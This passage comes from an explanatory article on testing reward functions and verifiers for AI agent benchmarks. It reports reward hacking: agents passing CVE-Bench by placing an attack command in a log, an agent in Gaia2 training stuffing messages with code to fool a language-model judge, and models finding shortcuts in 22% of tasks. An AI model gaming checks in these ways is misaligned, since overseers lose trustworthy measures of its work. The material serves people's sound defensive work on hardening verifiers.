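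Trivial agents would also have exposed flaws in several other rewards. An agent that takes one harmless step and stops would have shown that Belcamino and colleagues' reward gives 0.1 points for doing very little. One that gives the same answer to every request would have revealed the TravelPlanner shortcut. The test takes almost no effort, yet Zhu and colleagues found no published score for a trivial agent on nine of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

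A reward that gives trivial agents low scores can still be unsound. It may reject valid plans, and the test won't show this because trivial agents never produce a valid plan, except on tasks where doing nothing is correct. The test also misses exploits that are too complex for a trivial agent to carry out.

### A checklist for comparing states

Zhu and colleagues turned what they learned into a checklist for benchmark designers. Three of its items concern rewards that inspect the state an agent leaves behind:

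- The target should include every state that a successful agent could reach. Otherwise the reward rejects good work.
- The check should cover parts of the state that the task has nothing to do with, as well as those it is meant to change. Otherwise side effects go unnoticed.
- The target should be complex enough that a random or trivial change is unlikely to reach it.

They applied these items to τ-bench, to the desktop benchmark OSWorld and to WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

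| Benchmark | Includes every good outcome | Checks unrelated state | Resists trivial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Yes | Yes | No |
| WebArena | Yes | No | Yes |
| OSWorld | Yes | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues' decision to pass τ-bench on the first checklist item looks wrong. They judged that each task has a single correct final database, but Cuadron and colleagues' review showed that some tasks have more than one good outcome. Even with a checklist, someone still has to try the alternatives.

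A check can also rely on a sign of success that can appear even when the agent has failed. Zhu and colleagues found this flaw in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that some of them had helped build. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for a command that the attack uses but didn't check whether the command had run. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere, which inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points.

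### Plans with a known verdict

The next test scores plans that the designer already knows to be good or bad, starting with the reference plan. The reference plan is worth scoring again from time to time, because the environment can change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because live websites had changed since the benchmark came out. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

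Testing a reward on valid alternative plans and deliberately broken ones reveals more. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used both to test a fairly elaborate verifier. Gaia2 is a benchmark of 800 hand-written tasks, plus 320 variants, on a simulated phone with apps for things such as email, calendars and taxis. For each task, people listed the smallest set of state-changing actions that completes it and the dependencies between them, as in a partial-order plan.

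The verifier ignores actions that only read data, since an agent can find the same information in many ways. It compares the remaining actions with the reference as follows:

1. It counts how often the agent used each state-changing tool. The counts must equal those in the reference.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each one comes after those it depends on.
3. For each reference action, it looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and has no match yet. Some details must be identical, such as which email the agent replied to. For free text, a language model judges whether the two versions are equivalent.
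4. It checks that the agent had already taken every action that this one depends on.
5. If the task sets a delay, the agent must act no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The agent passes if every reference action has a match.

In the office errands, the state-changing actions are booking the room, sending the letter and paying the invoice. None of them depends on another, so all 90 valid orders pass. An assistant that pays twice fails the count, and so does one that deletes a colleague's booking and then restores it. But the verifier does not check reading, so it also passes an assistant that pays the invoice before reading it, as long as the payment details are right.

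It also rejects some good work. If the reference sends a message with the Chats app and the agent uses the Messages app, the agent fails. Froger and colleagues assume that such alternatives don't arise, because the tasks state the user's wishes precisely. An agent also fails if it adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. Froger and colleagues consider this an advantage over comparing final states, because whether the agent was right the first time can matter for safety.

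Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering reference solutions in ways they knew would keep them valid or make them invalid, then checking that the verdict changed only when it should. In the errands example, swapping the order of the letter and the payment should make no difference, but changing the invoice number should make the plan fail. A program can generate many such cases from one reference plan, so a designer can rerun them after every change to the rules. Froger and colleagues point out that these tests catch only mistakes someone has anticipated, and that an altered reference may not resemble anything a real agent would do.

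So they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The table compares their verifier with a language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in one prompt.

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Accepted runs that were valid | Valid runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |

These figures imply that about a third of the runs were valid, and that Gaia2's verifier accepted roughly 0.5% of the invalid runs while the language model alone accepted about 33%. J, the acceptance rate for valid runs minus the rate for invalid runs, is therefore about 0.94 for the verifier and 0.5 for the language model.

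Both verifiers used Llama 3.3 70B. When Froger and colleagues replaced it in Gaia2's verifier with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, the share of valid runs that the verifier rejected rose from 5% to 11%. They had written the judging instructions with Llama in mind. A designer who updates the model inside a verifier should repeat the tests, even if the new model is generally better.

### An exploit that appeared in training

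Froger and colleagues also used the verifier as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit a flaw in the first version. Some Gaia2 tasks require only one state-changing action, which is sending the user a message with the answer. The agent filled this message with increasingly complicated code. In the published example, the message contained no meaningful information, but the language model that judged the text accepted it.

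They repaired the verifier by adding a task-independent check on the general style of the text. This prevented the exploit in later training runs. They give no figures for how far the exploit had spread or how many good answers the style check rejects.

The language model was the weak point, but the rules around it offered little protection in these tasks, because with a single message there was almost nothing else to check. A good result on labelled runs also isn't enough to rule out this kind of failure. Ordinary agents rarely write messages full of code, so a sample of their runs would contain few of them, but training makes any message that earns a reward more common.

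### Comparing the reward's ranking with people's

A reward with several weighted terms has to rank plans sensibly as well as separate good from bad, and checking the ranking takes human judgment. In an early effort of this kind, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple sanity checks for reward functions. They found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they checked.

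Simple arithmetic can show that a reward favours risky behaviour even when it ranks outcomes in an order that looks right. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car receives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than a parked car. Driving has the higher average score whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. For parking to score higher at a risk of one crash per million trips, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 10 million points.

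Muslimani and colleagues measure such disagreements with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People compare pairs of trajectories, or mixtures such as the 90–10 gamble, and say which they prefer. The designer then works out which of each pair has the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

- P is the number of pairs that people and the reward put in the same order.
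- Q is the number that they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number that are tied only under the reward.
- Y is the number that only people consider tied.

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means that the reward reverses every preference. The driving example has four options, which form six pairs. Most people would prefer the parked car to the gamble. The reward reverses that pair but gets the other five right, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

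Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes the coefficient in tasks that continue indefinitely, if the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change it either. Both changes are harmless, so a test that reacted to them would raise false alarms.

The coefficient can underrate a sound verifier. Suppose people rank 12 trajectories from best to worst, and a pass-or-fail rule correctly accepts the best six. The rule makes no mistakes, but it ties 30 of the 66 pairs, so its coefficient is only 0.74. If the designer wants all valid plans to score the same, the people ranking them need to be able to mark plans as equal.

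The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. A reward that orders 11 of 12 trajectories correctly but ranks the worst one first gets 11 of the 66 pairs wrong and scores 0.67. A reward that mixes up several mediocre trajectories could get the same score, but ranking the worst trajectory first is far more dangerous because training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common. If the sample leaves out that trajectory, the coefficient is 1.

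### How well the ranking test works

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, using a small grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the reward that trained better agents in 65% of choices without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. They also found the work easier with the coefficient. But the expert's ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained none of the errors and disagreements that real people would introduce.

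*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a harder problem, in which eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game where a spacecraft must land between two flags. One of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching pairs of video clips. All participants could see the return of every trajectory, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

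Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had the coefficient and 20% when they didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. Given the published mean and standard error, one of the five people without the coefficient must have written a reward that nearly always worked, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. The coefficient lowered the reported workload by 30%, but participants who had it still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

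The number of comparisons matters too. In the grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. Small samples worked less well in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write candidate rewards for a racing agent. Training a full-strength agent takes about ten days, so they wanted to discard poor rewards before training. Their system generated ten rewards per round and trained agents only on the five with the highest coefficients.

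Ma and colleagues later tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two rewards would produce the preferred driver. It did comfortably better than chance only when calculated from about 100 comparisons. The system had collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that using the coefficient to filter rewards had probably done little good. The preferences came from a model that examined videos and driving data. It agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 79% of the time.

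These results are compatible. Twelve fully ranked trajectories provide 66 comparisons, and the grid-world result concerns only whether a small sample gives the same coefficient as a large one. Predicting how an agent will drive after training is harder. For an office assistant, ranking a dozen trajectories can expose an obviously bad weighting, but doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between two similar rewards.

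When researchers know the true reward, they can calculate the coefficient without asking anyone. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) did this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, using 500 trajectories from each of three simulations: pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. They found that rewards a language model wrote from an extremely detailed description of the true reward were often no better aligned than rewards written without any description. Designers therefore need to test rules written by a language model as much as rules they write themselves.

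Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their trajectories from agents in training on the true reward, which suits their purpose of comparing rewards. But this training doesn't encourage agents to exploit a flawed reward, so the trajectories may contain few examples of the behavior the flaw encourages. A designer looking for exploits should add trajectories from agents partly trained on the reward being tested.

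### Searching for exploits and repairing the verifier

The test that takes the most work is searching for behaviour that scores well without doing the task. Language models can now do much of this search. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three advanced models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 computing tasks from five benchmarks. The models couldn't see the checking code, but they found at least one exploit in 409 tasks, or 22%. Many of these tasks had several unrelated exploits, so fixing the first one would not have made them safe.

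Zeng and colleagues then automated the repairs. Their method first moves the verifier into a separate workspace that the agent can't alter, and copies across only the files that it needs to check. Then it repeats these steps:

1. One model, the hacker, reads the checking code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task. Another model judges whether a high-scoring attempt really was a hack.
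2. A model acting as fixer studies the successful attack and changes the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of files to copy.
3. A reviewer rejects any change that weakens the checks or alters the task.
4. The new verifier scores a stored collection of legitimate solutions, all of which must pass.
5. A model that has seen neither the checking code nor a solution attempts the task from scratch and must also pass.

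If a change fails any of these checks, the fixer tries again. The process stops when the hacker finds nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

The last two checks guard against false negatives. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a proposed repair, but a fresh attempt solved the problem in a new way that needed a file the repair had left off the list. Testing only with stored solutions would have missed that the repair blocked a valid approach. The fixer restored the file and kept the protection against attacks.

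A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, repaired 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench. Stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks. The table shows success rates for Claude Opus 5, which made three attempts of each kind at every task.

| Verifier | Ordinary attempts that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits as hints | Attacks with the checking code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
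| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After up to 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Same, without checks on the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Moving the verifier stopped most of the known attacks but hardly hindered an attacker that could read the checking code. Repeated repairs helped more against that attacker. When the fixer instead made a single repair after seeing a batch of up to 15 successful attacks, attacks by an attacker that could read the code still worked 83.3% of the time. The hacker has to attack the repaired verifier, because a repair can leave or create a weakness that earlier attacks didn't use.

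Legitimate solutions mostly still passed. On Terminal Bench, the pass rate for ordinary attempts changed by about two points or less for each of the three strong models. Without any checks on the repairs, Opus 5's rate fell by 22 points, so repairs aimed only at blocking attacks will reject a lot of good work. Pass rates fell further on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate dropped from 92.5% to 84.5%. These rates count every ordinary attempt that earned the reward, so part of the drop could come from bad solutions that no longer pass.

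An attacker with the checking code still succeeded against the repaired verifiers in most attempts. Zeng and colleagues also report that, across the study's three benchmarks, 68.1% of the tasks that Opus 5 could originally exploit without help withstood three such attempts after the repairs. An exploit that works one time in five would go unnoticed in three attempts about half the time, and an agent in training may make thousands of attempts. Zeng and colleagues leave training on the repaired verifiers to future work.

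The method also relies on a model to judge what counts as a hack. If that model classifies an office assistant's comments on an unrelated support ticket as acceptable, the search will never report them and the fixer will never forbid them. Someone therefore has to decide what the task permits before the search begins.

Some exploits will survive until training, where withheld verifiers and planted shortcuts can help to detect them. The saved records of past runs offer another source of evidence. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. For each suspicious event, a language model had to establish that the test had exposed something it shouldn't have, that the agent had used it, and that the agent had received credit as a result. It also had to cite the evidence, which later checks compared with the records. Where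 possible, Shao and colleagues calculated

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In the cases they could compare, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is full marks. A designer can use G to decide which flaws to repair first, since training has little reason to reinforce a shortcut that barely changes the score. Shao and colleagues add that a flawed scoring rule can inflate a score even if the agent has no strategy for exploiting it, so an audit should also examine runs that show no sign of exploitation.

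### Seven plans to score before training

A designer can apply the less demanding tests to the office errands in a few minutes. The table shows the result a sound reward must give for each of seven plans, then the results from three rewards: the longest-common-subsequence (LCS) match with the reference A1 A2 B1 B2 C1 C2; a check that the room is booked, the letter sent and the invoice paid; and Gaia2's matching of state-changing actions. The table assumes that the early payment happens to be for the right amount and that the LCS match compares only the names of the steps.

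| Plan | Sound reward | LCS match | Goal tests only | Gaia2's matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | 0/6 | Fail | Fail |
| Does the errands in reverse order (C1 C2 B1 B2 A1 A2) | Pass | 2/6 | Pass | Pass |
| Pays the invoice before reading it (A1 A2 B1 B2 C2 C1) | Fail | 5/6 | Pass | Pass |
| Follows the reference, then deletes a colleague's booking | Fail | 6/6 | Pass | Fail |
| Looks up the address twice | Pass | 6/6 | Pass | Pass |
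| Pays the invoice twice | Fail | 6/6 | Pass | Fail |
| Books a different, equally suitable room | Pass | 6/6 | Pass | Fail |

For a reward with graded scores, every plan marked "Pass" must score higher than every plan marked "Fail", because GRPO learns only from comparisons. The LCS match breaks this rule by scoring the reversed errands below three plans that should fail. The goal tests accept every good plan, but also three bad ones.

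Gaia2's matching has two flaws, which the designer can repair by changing the rules to accept a payment only after the assistant has read the invoice, and to accept any suitable room. The designer should then score all seven plans again and look for good plans that the new rules reject. One such plan, which becomes the eighth test, is to pay without reading the invoice when the user has already supplied the details.
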